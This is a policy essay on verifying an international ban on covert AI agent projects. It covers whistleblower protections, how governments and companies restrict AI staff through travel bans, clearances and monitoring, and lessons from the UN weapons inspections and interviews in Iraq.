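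An asylum clause would have to avoid the problem Vanunu encountered. Scher and colleagues suggest that the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment so that reporting on AI clearly qualifies. The Convention also covers only people who are outside their own country, so the treaty should let people apply while still at home, for instance at an embassy. Even then, the home government could stop them from leaving. The Chinese astrophysicist Fang Lizhi took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing in 1989 and waited about a year for permission to leave.

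Other parts of the draft agreement would weaken its protections for whistleblowers. Article X requires the technical body to protect the identity of people who report, but the body would also have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the Chinese government would receive the report, and the details could identify the engineer even without a name. The agreement should exempt identities from the sharing rule and let the technical body withhold a report from the accused state until inspectors arrive.

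The accused state could also block any response. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to order an inspection of a suspected site or penalize a member for mistreating a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI agreement could copy this rule only if its council had more members.

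### Would a government that cheats honor these protections?

A government willing to break the main rule would probably punish the person who exposed it. It could charge the engineer with theft or fraud to hide the real reason, or hold the trial in secret as Israel and Russia did.

The protections could still help. An engineer who escaped could rely on other members' promises of asylum. For one who stayed, the protections might work if only one ministry was cheating, or if the government badly wanted good relations abroad, as Russia's did in 1994. They would also make retaliation a separate violation, which might be easier to prove than the project itself, because inspectors can more easily establish that an engineer is in prison than what a data center has trained.

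A prosecution can also confirm a leak. Joshua Lederberg, then president of the New York Academy of Sciences, urged Russia to drop its case against Mirzayanov. Otherwise, he said, "we must conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth" (quoted in *Post Soviet Sakharovs*, 2016). The inference is imperfect because governments also prosecute people for revealing lawful secrets. A treaty could let the Verifier see the charges against any arrested AI worker and speak to the worker in private.

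A government's refusal to accept the protections would be a clear warning only if few honest governments refused. Suppose that 2 percent of countries plan to cheat, and that 80 percent of those refuse. If 40 percent of honest countries also refuse, perhaps to protect military secrets, a refusal raises the chance that a country plans to cheat from 2 percent to only about 4 percent. If just 2 percent of honest countries refuse, the chance rises to about 45 percent. But a government that intended to ignore the protections would lose little by accepting them. If only 10 percent of the cheaters refused, that 45 percent would fall to about 9 percent.

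A Verifier could learn more from what governments did after signing than from the signature itself, because passing the secrecy exception, advertising it to AI staff and letting them visit the Verifier's office would all be harder to fake. A government that did these things for years and then abruptly stopped would deserve particular suspicion, especially if it gave no reason that the Verifier could check.

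## How do states and companies keep key staff from leaving or talking?

A government with a secret project would rather prevent disclosures than prosecute people afterwards. It can prevent them by controlling whom it hires, where its staff live and whether they can go abroad. Companies use milder versions of some of these controls to protect their technology.

| Control | How it makes a report less likely | How it can fail |
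|---|---|---|
| Selection and vetting | Keeps out people with doubts, grievances or foreign ties | People change their minds after years in a job |
| Isolation | Leaves staff with few outsiders to tell | Projects need suppliers, visitors and new ideas |
| Travel limits | Deny staff a safe place to speak | Senior staff may have to travel for work |
| Pressure through family | Makes relatives suffer for a report | Relatives may leave too, or the insider may go without them |
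| Surveillance | Catches people as they collect evidence or contact outsiders | It cannot see what people remember |
| Privilege and pay | Give staff more to lose | Some people care more about the danger than the money |

### Closed cities and Soviet travel rules

The Soviet Union put many of its nuclear weapons scientists in closed cities, which did not appear on public maps and had code names such as Arzamas-16. Guards controlled the gates, and outsiders needed permission to enter. In return, residents got better housing, food and schools than most Soviet citizens. A scientist who caused trouble could lose these benefits along with the job. Many residents came to value the arrangement. Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, is still closed.

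States could restrict people's travel long after their secret work ended. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his clearance in 1968 after his essay criticizing Soviet policy appeared abroad. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the government refused to let him travel to collect it because he knew state secrets. A treaty that guaranteed free travel only to current staff would leave out former staff like Sakharov, who may be more willing to talk because they no longer have a job to lose.

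Pasechnik was able to defect without breaking Biopreparat's travel rules, because his institute wanted foreign equipment and he, as its director, was an obvious person to send. A covert AI project might have less need to send staff abroad, since they can read foreign research and download code from their own country.

### Pressure through families

Pasechnik defected even though his wife was still in the Soviet Union, and Alibek took his family with him. In Iraq, fear for relatives seems to have kept at least one important witness quiet. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's uranium centrifuge program, buried documents and components in his garden after the 1991 war, on the government's orders. He revealed them to the Americans only after Saddam Hussein fell in 2003, and later wrote that he had feared for his family. The timing fits his account, but by then he also wanted to move to the United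 States, which gave him a good reason to cooperate.

Relatives can also carry information out. The journalist James Risen recounts in *State of War* (2006) that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA sent about 30 relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to ask the scientists about their work. All the relatives reported that the programs had ended, which was true, but the CIA did not act on their reports.

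North Korea usually makes diplomats leave at least one close relative at home. When its acting ambassador in Rome went into hiding in 2018, his teenage daughter was soon back in North Korea, and the government said she had asked to return. North Korean weapons scientists seldom travel, and outsiders know little about how the government treats their families.

### China's limits on AI staff

China has tightened its controls on AI staff in steps. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* summarizes a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, but had not banned them from going. The officials reportedly feared that travelers would reveal sensitive information, or that the US government would detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

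Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that by May 2026, Chinese officials had told a number of founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they must get approval before going abroad. China had long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, but it was now choosing people by their importance to the country and not just by their rank or employer. The industry ministry and the two companies did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that researchers had to hand their passports to their employers. That detail is doubtful, because the Bloomberg report it cites describes the practice only at state-owned enterprises.

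In September the limits were extended to families, according to another Bloomberg report relayed in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives reportedly now need approval even for short trips abroad. The measures do not stop all travel, and it is unclear whether they apply to the families of everyone on the list.

China also uses exit bans, state orders that stop a person from leaving the country. In the spring of 2026 the authorities barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving while investigating its $2 billion sale to Meta. New rules that took effect on September 15 made such bans easier to impose. Government departments can now bar citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules, if the breach may endanger industrial or technological security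 (Zhou, 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). The rules set no time limit for these bans. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold the notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might only learn about the ban at the airport.

ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China said the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not citizens with legitimate reasons to go abroad. That statement would do little to reassure an engineer who wanted to take evidence to a Verifier, because carrying training code out of the country could itself break the technology-transfer rules.

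The text of the rules is public, but almost everything known about the approval lists comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, so nobody outside the government can say whether the lists cover dozens of people or thousands.

### Clearances and monitoring in the United States

The American government relies more on vetting people and watching them at work. Before someone gets a security clearance, investigators examine their finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and may interview friends and relatives. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that this can take months or years, and that some applicants must take a polygraph test. Americans with clearances also generally need approval for private trips abroad. The usual penalty for travelling without approval is losing the clearance, and with it the job, whereas Chinese border officers can stop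 a researcher from boarding the plane.

Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after his disclosures, told AI Frontiers that the NSA had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. The agency began to require two authorized people to approve sensitive tasks, monitored staff for unusual behavior and commissioned independent audits.

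A two-person rule makes it much harder for employees to copy evidence. If one employee in 100 would be willing to take a file to a Verifier, and willingness is independent, only one pair in 10,000 would both be willing. But the rule doesn't stop either employee from describing what they know.

Vetting is especially difficult in AI because many of the best researchers are foreign. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier researchers come from China. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe American strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent". The US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, and close relatives in China can delay or prevent a citizen's approval. A secret government project would have to relax its standards or do without many of the strongest candidates.

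Leaving them out would give a Verifier fewer potential witnesses inside the project, and those who remained would have weaker ties abroad. But the rejected researchers would still be working in the field and might notice which colleagues had disappeared into classified work.

AI companies have adopted some of the same methods. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI used fingerprint scans to control access to certain rooms and kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection. Anthropic announced the same year that two people had to approve access to its model weights. Meta fired about 20 employees in early 2025 for leaking confidential information. Staff who know their employer looks for leakers may reasonably doubt that they could send a report unnoticed, even if a confidentiality agreement could not lawfully stop them.

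### Does tight security suggest a violation?

Honest developers have good reasons to fear theft. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights could copy them easily. The most capable intelligence services can put more than 1,000 people on an operation and might recruit employees at every level of a company. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets while he was setting up a business in China.

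Limits on travel and conversation also have a legitimate purpose, which is to guard against spying and accidental leaks. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence threats highly feasible for every class of adversary, including the weakest. Employees can also accidentally give away a valuable technique in a conference talk or over dinner. Security systems can detect that someone is copying a file but not why, so an alarm that catches a thief will also catch an engineer collecting training logs for a Verifier.

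Sella Nevo, who led an earlier RAND study on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest measures need to cover only the small groups who work directly with the most advanced models. A Verifier could use this as a rough guide to which restrictions are suspicious. A company can easily justify restrictions on a few dozen people who handle the weights. Restrictions on everyone in the building are harder to explain, and restrictions on spouses and children, who have no access to the weights, are harder still. A government might answer that it wants to keep researchers from emigrating, which is a real economic motive and would not violate a ban on agents.

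A sudden tightening of security may not indicate a hidden agent project, even though it might seem more revealing than security that has always been strict. China recently tightened its controls several times while no treaty forbade it to build anything. Suppose that 2 percent of countries have a hidden project. If half of those tighten their controls sharply in a given year, and 20 percent of honest countries do the same out of fear of spies, a tightening raises the chance of a project from 2 percent to only about 5 percent. If the Verifier instead counts only changes that the government cannot explain, and sees these in 30 percent of violators and 2 percent of honest countries, the chance rises to about 23 percent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a tightening justifies asking questions and not much more.

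The Verifier would also need a baseline, which public records could help provide. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study of people who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The study traced the full careers of more than 10,000 of them, using histories they had posted themselves. A Verifier could repeat this every year and look for people who had stopped publishing and traveling, much as Rotblat proposed with his register. But full histories were available for only about 40 percent of the conference's 25,677 authors, so many apparent disappearances would just be gaps in the data.

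A patient government could impose its controls on staff years before it started the project, so sudden changes in those controls are more likely to expose violators who are in a hurry.

### What control costs

Strict controls can drive away the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg points out that engineers with international ambitions may leave China early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. Damien Ma, director of the research center Carnegie China, said in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

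The controls may also put off foreigners. China has created a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants. Yet The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way. Language, pay and politics could explain much of this gap, and most of it must have opened before the latest restrictions.

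China does not seem to be running short of researchers. The Carnegie China study found that 41 percent of the elite researchers it tracked worked there in 2025, up from 27 percent three years earlier, while the share in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent. The study attributes the change partly to jobs in China's AI industry and partly to stricter American visa rules. Its data predate the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported in 2026, so they can't show whether that requirement has made people leave. A covert project might need only a few hundred people, and China could lose many more than that and still staff one.

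The American version has drawbacks too. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Wartime scientists at Los Alamos accepted living on a closed site and discussing their work only with close colleagues, but they had fewer well-paid alternatives. Restrictions also slow down the people who stay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and speed to be sharper for protecting techniques than for protecting weights, because techniques spread through conversations that researchers need to do their work.

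Pay has fewer of these drawbacks. Chinese AI and chip companies have been giving engineers shares to keep them from leaving, as American companies have long done. Someone with valuable shares has a reason to stay and keep quiet. This may be the most useful control for the organizers of a covert project, because it looks like ordinary business and a Verifier could hardly object to it.

### What a treaty could demand

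The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid governments from restricting the movement of anyone who had reported a violation. But travel controls mostly stop people who have not yet reported anything, so a treaty would have to protect all staff on advanced AI projects, including those who have reported nothing, and for several years after they leave.

The treaty could allow exit bans only for ordinary crimes and require governments to tell the Verifier about each ban and the reasons for it. China's new rules already require written reasons in most cases, but they make an exception for national security. The treaty would have to remove that exception, at least for a confidential notice to the Verifier. It could also bar governments from making researchers' relatives ask permission to travel. Free travel for relatives should be easier to defend than free travel for researchers,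 because it would expose few technical secrets.

Regular attendance at international conferences would give staff a chance to talk to outsiders. A government would send its most loyal people if it chose all the delegates, so the Verifier should pick some of them. Other countries would have to grant visas and promise not to arrest delegates. China has some reason to fear that its delegates would be detained, since Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018. Meeting in a neutral country might make such promises easier to believe.

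Even governments with nothing to hide would resist a general right to travel, because foreign companies would try to hire the visiting staff and foreign intelligence services would try to recruit them. The United States would have to relax its rules for people with clearances. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors in the staff's own country, which would demand less of governments and let them keep some of their protection against theft.

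However, someone who reported a violation in such a meeting would still live under the government they had accused, and so would their family. The treaty could reduce this danger by letting every employee take their family abroad at least once a year without giving a reason. An employee could then wait to report until the whole family was out of the country, and the trip would not arouse suspicion because colleagues would take similar trips.

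## Can inspectors uncover hidden work by interviewing researchers?

A Verifier can choose researchers itself and ask them what they have been working on, rather than wait for volunteers. UN inspectors did this in Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked there from 1991 to 1998, and its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had less than four months there before the American-led invasion of March 2003. UNSCOM's interviews helped to expose a biological weapons program that Iraq had denied. UNMOVIC's interviewees mostly had no weapons to reveal, and few Western officials believed them.

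### How UNSCOM compared testimony with purchase records

Iraq told UNSCOM that its biological work had been a small defensive project, on which ten people did research until 1990. Deseret News' *Hussein hides germ weapons, inspectors say* (1994) reports that inspectors interviewed all ten. The interviews could prove little by themselves, because the Iraqi government had supplied the names and could tell all ten what to say.

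In the autumn of 1994 the inspectors began instead by listing the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had imported and trying to account for all of it. They then carried out more inspections and interviewed more than 50 Iraqis about the findings, according to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*. By February 1995 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq had made biological weapons, and it confronted the government, which denied everything.

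Iraq's explanation for the growth media was that an import agency had bought it for hospitals and had ordered too much by mistake. In a report to the Security Council that April, UNSCOM (1995) listed details that did not fit:

- The agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so this was enough for almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.
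- Hospitals normally receive growth media in packages of 1 kg or less, because it spoils quickly once opened. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg.
- About 17 tons were missing. Iraq said it had sent them to hospitals where rioters later destroyed them, along with the paperwork. It claimed to have sent none to regions that had no riots.

Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them. Memorizing a cover story such as "we bought it for hospitals" is much easier than preparing consistent answers about package sizes, expiry dates and riots. Each new answer also gave the inspectors something else to check. For example, Iraq said that bombing had destroyed four container-filling machines at one site, but it had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out of that site before the bombing and lost none.

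Nasir Hindawi, who had headed the program, told CNN in 2003 that he had been instructed to describe its main factory as peaceful. He added that "the inspectors were not fooled", according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*.

However, the interviews did not produce a full confession. Iraq declared 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General* (1995). Interviews also helped expose Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX by revealing gaps in its declarations, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. The rest of the evidence came from purchase records, suppliers, documents, defectors and chemical samples.

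### The dispute over private interviews

In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 strengthened inspectors' rights, allowing them to interview anyone inside or outside Iraq without a government observer and to help witnesses and their families leave the country. It also required Iraq to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programs. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) points out that the list Iraq supplied in December omitted people Iraq had named in earlier declarations.

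UNMOVIC made slow progress with private interviews. The table combines a January statement published by the IAEA (2003), UNMOVIC's quarterly report, a March speech by UNMOVIC's head Hans Blix (reproduced by Al-Bab), and the final count in Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

| Date in 2003 | People asked for a private interview | Private interviews agreed to or held |
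|---|---|---|
| January 28 | 16 | 0 |
| February 28 | 28 | 3 |
| March 7 | 38 | 10 |
| March 18, when the inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

At first, the people UNMOVIC approached insisted on bringing a minder, a government official whose presence at an interview discourages candor. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* says that the government reportedly discouraged scientists from speaking alone. The government gave way in February under UN pressure, according to Reuters, but some scientists then insisted on tape-recording their interviews. In March UNMOVIC called off an interview with a chemical researcher who insisted on this. It was the fifth interview since February 28 to fail over an interviewee's conditions, while nine had taken place, according to a statement published by the IAEA. UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003)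 reports that a biologist came to another appointment but rejected the location and format.

Blix suggested in January that witnesses might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. A tape would provide that proof, but it would also let the authorities check every word. An honest scientist may also have wanted a tape out of a reasonable fear of being misquoted. UNMOVIC later found that inspectors who compared notes after an interview had often understood it very differently, and that some of its own recordings were unintelligible.

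The IAEA's nuclear inspectors had similar difficulties. They interviewed 17 people at places of their own choosing. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), interviewees first demanded an observer and later agreed to speak alone if they could tape the interview. Only two spoke without an observer or a recording. The agency still found most of the interviews very helpful.

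Inspectors made little use of their right to interview people abroad. Blix had been wary of it and said in late 2002 that UNMOVIC was not a defection agency, but by March he intended to request such interviews. The IAEA had settled the arrangements, including guarantees of asylum, by the time the approach of war ended the inspections. Even with more time, the inspectors could hardly have moved all the relatives whom the government might punish.

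### When the denials were true

Many of the scientists who denied in 2003 that Iraq had banned weapons were telling the truth. Iraq had destroyed its stocks, as Kamel had said in 1995, and had not resumed production. But Western officials could dismiss any denial as the result of fear or coaching. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Saddam Hussein had made scientists sign documents acknowledging that they could be executed for revealing secrets. Inspectors regarded their failure to get private interviews as "a clear sign of noncooperation", according to the news digest Daily Alert.

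The inspectors had good reasons for suspicion. After Kamel left, the Iraqi government itself said that he had ordered technical staff to hide information from UNSCOM. Iraq had also lied in 1992, when it declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles but had destroyed only 83, to hide that it was making its own missile engines.

Denials should make a hidden program seem less likely, though they are weaker evidence when researchers are afraid to talk. Suppose a Verifier thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a program exists and interviews ten people who would know about it, and all ten deny it. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of revealing a real program, the denials should lower the Verifier's estimate to about 26 percent. If fear cut that chance to 1 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

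The same caution applies to refusals, because inspectors can infer little from a refusal about what someone knows when even innocent people are afraid of their government. Of the 54 private interviews that UNMOVIC requested, 40 never took place, although Iraq had no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons program. Some of the 40 might have taken place if the inspectors had stayed longer.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, questioned many of the same people once Saddam had lost power. Several sources admitted that research on a bacterial pesticide at Iraq's main germ factory had been a cover for keeping its equipment after 1991. But the scientists still generally denied that Iraq had made biological weapons after that year. Their denials were more convincing because they were now confessing to other deceptions, but they still had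 reasons to lie, since many were in American custody and feared prosecution. David Albright, a former inspector, criticized how the Americans were interrogating them, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. The strongest confirmation of the scientists' denials was that extensive searches found no stockpiles.

One of the survey group's interviews explained what had happened to Iraqi anthrax that inspectors still could not account for in 2003. The inspectors had to leave Iraq before they could interview the scientists who had destroyed it. UNMOVIC reports that Iraqi scientists admitted only in 2004 that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a site Iraq had never declared. Rihab Taha, who had led much of the work, explained that her team had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been afraid to tell him.

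A skilled questioner might have noticed in 2003 that this part of the story was false, but the lie concealed a dangerous embarrassment, not a hidden stockpile. An inconsistency can show that a witness is hiding something without showing what it is. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that Blix similarly warned in June 2003 against assuming that weapons existed just because Iraq could not account for them.

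### What made interviews useful

According to UNMOVIC's review, many of its inspectors asked vague questions hoping for a lead, but seldom got one. The review recommends that interviewers know the subject in detail and plan who will ask which questions. Interpreters need technical knowledge too, because inspectors could easily mistake a poor translation for an admission. When a second translator checked a translated document, the meaning often changed.

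Technical knowledge also helps questioners find subjects that a witness can discuss safely. UNMOVIC's inspectors had to phrase questions so that a slip would not endanger the witness. A question about the size of a drum sounds harmless and has a definite answer. Asking whether the country has a secret weapons program puts the witness at risk and is likely to produce a denial whether or not the program exists.

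The IAEA's interviews in Iraq show that interviewing can also support a claim that nothing is going on. Iraq gave the agency a list of 430 important technical staff from its old nuclear program, with their current workplaces. The inspectors used the list and interviews with centrifuge experts to trace the team that had tried to enrich uranium. Fewer than a third of its members still worked for its successor company, so Iraq no longer had the group of specialists that a revived program would have needed. The agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revival, and there had been none.

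Repeated interviews give the questioner time to compare each answer with documents and other people's statements. The private interviews in Baghdad could last up to four hours, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*, but even a long session gives no chance to check records before the next question. Later sessions also let an honest witness correct mistakes. In 1995, for example, no Iraqi representative could recall the exact date on which an order to destroy the biological weapons was given. Officials said it was an oral order from four years earlier. The representatives may have been evading the question, but few people could remember the exact date of a conversation after four years.

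### An interview about a declared training run

Interviews with AI researchers could follow either of two existing models. As Scher notes, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. But a representative of the inspected state attends and may object to questions as irrelevant. Resolution 1441 let inspectors exclude such observers, but the Security Council imposed it on Iraq, which had lost one war and faced another. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept the same terms for their own laboratories. Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but this could bring back the problem of having a state observer in the room.

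As a compromise, the Prover and the Verifier could agree in advance on a neutral referee and the permitted subjects. The referee would block questions about trade secrets, and no one from the Prover would attend. To settle the dispute over tape recorders, the referee could keep the only recording, sealed and stored abroad, and open it only if the witness claimed to have been misquoted.

A company might declare a three-week training run in March on 2,000 chips and say it was training a coding tool limited to 20 actions per attempt at a task. The Verifier would want to know whether the run actually trained an agent.

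The Verifier should choose the witnesses itself. The Iraqi lists show why it should first compare the staff list with earlier declarations and other records. If 60 people worked on the run, six of them know that the declaration is false, and the Verifier picks 12 at random, it has a 75 percent chance of picking at least one of the six. It should also add a few people by role, such as a technician who repaired the cluster at night, a contractor who graded the system's attempts, and someone who has since left the team. Interviewing people separately on the same day would make it harder for them to coordinate their stories. Like the routine visits described earlier, the interviews should all be the same length.

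The questions should have short answers that the Verifier can compare with other evidence:

| Question | What the Verifier could compare the answer with | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| On what dates did you work on this run, and when did it stop? | The declaration and power records | How the training worked |
| Did a typical attempt take fewer than 20 actions, 20 to 200, or more? | The declared limit and other witnesses' answers | The tasks and how the company scored them |
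| Could the system change anything outside its test environment? | The declared list of tools and permissions | The code that connected it to those tools |
| Did a person approve its actions during the run? | The declaration and the contractors' answers | What the system was doing |
| Who left the team, and what do they work on now? | Staff lists and declarations of other projects | The technical content of their new work |

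A questioner should usually ask for the witness's account before revealing what the Verifier already knows. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues had police trainees question people about a mock theft. Trainees taught to hold back the evidence and use it strategically were right about whether a suspect was lying 85 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those without the training. Liars tended to contradict evidence they didn't know the questioner had. Holding back evidence would work less well on a team that knew what its company had declared, but the team might not know what the Verifier's own power meters had recorded.

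Suppose the technician remembers repairing a network switch for the run on March 26, five days after it supposedly ended. The power records show heavy use that night, and the contractor says that attempts often took more than 200 actions. These answers would justify a second session, where the questioner could show the technician the power records. But the technician might have mixed up two projects, and the contractor might have graded a different system, so the Verifier could then ask the company to declare what the cluster was running that night and check the code under supervision.

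Inspectors should ask some questions about events that nobody disputes, such as a known power failure. If honest employees typically misdate that event by a week, a five-day discrepancy about the training run is weak evidence of deception. Perfect agreement on small details could be more suspicious, because it might indicate that employees rehearsed their answers.

The Verifier should also decide beforehand what would count in the company's favor. UNMOVIC warns that making a country prove it has no weapons leads to "enduring difficulties and unending inspections". If the interviews are consistent and match the power records, the Verifier could close the inquiry into that run until it receives new information. Without a way to close the inquiry, an honest company would have little reason to cooperate.

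It is uncertain how well such interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are less sure. An interview would fail if the witness believed a cover story, unless the inspectors asked about facts the story could not explain.

### Would a lie detector help?

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific event can distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, but far from perfectly. It expected them to be less accurate for screening employees, because an examiner looking for unknown misconduct has to ask vaguer questions. It found them too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on for security screening.

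The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* gives the example of 10,000 employees who include ten spies, which has become its best-known example. A polygraph test more accurate than the council thought likely for screening could catch eight of the spies, but 1,598 innocent people would also fail. If failing required stronger evidence of deception, 39 innocent people would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

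If ten of a company's 300 relevant staff were hiding a violation, about 54 people would fail the test at the first of those settings, but only eight of them would be among the ten. At an honest company of the same size, about 48 would fail. Chance alone could easily account for a difference of six, so the number of failures would hardly help a Verifier tell the two companies apart. Accomplices might also learn ways to beat the test.

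Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. In 2024 Alicia von Schenk and colleagues trained a language model to detect false written statements about people's weekend plans. It classified about two-thirds of the statements correctly, which was better than human judges but much too unreliable to support an accusation against a state. The liars also had little at stake and no government to coach them. Hartwig's trainees scored higher, but their method required evidence to compare with the suspect's story, so it is closer to UNSCOM's work on the growth media than to automated lie detection.

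Scher would nevertheless sponsor research on lie detection and use it to screen researchers and officials who might know about secret projects. He ranks it seventh of his eight mechanisms for detecting covert projects, and argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. That is reasonable if the Verifier has other ways to investigate, but following up 48 false alarms at an honest company might leave it little time for better leads.

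Governments could also abuse a better lie detector, which is why Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing one. A government could use it to test citizens' loyalty or to undermine the confidential meetings between AI staff and the Verifier. After each round of meetings, the government could ask every employee whether they had reported anything, and a reliable lie detector would identify those who had.
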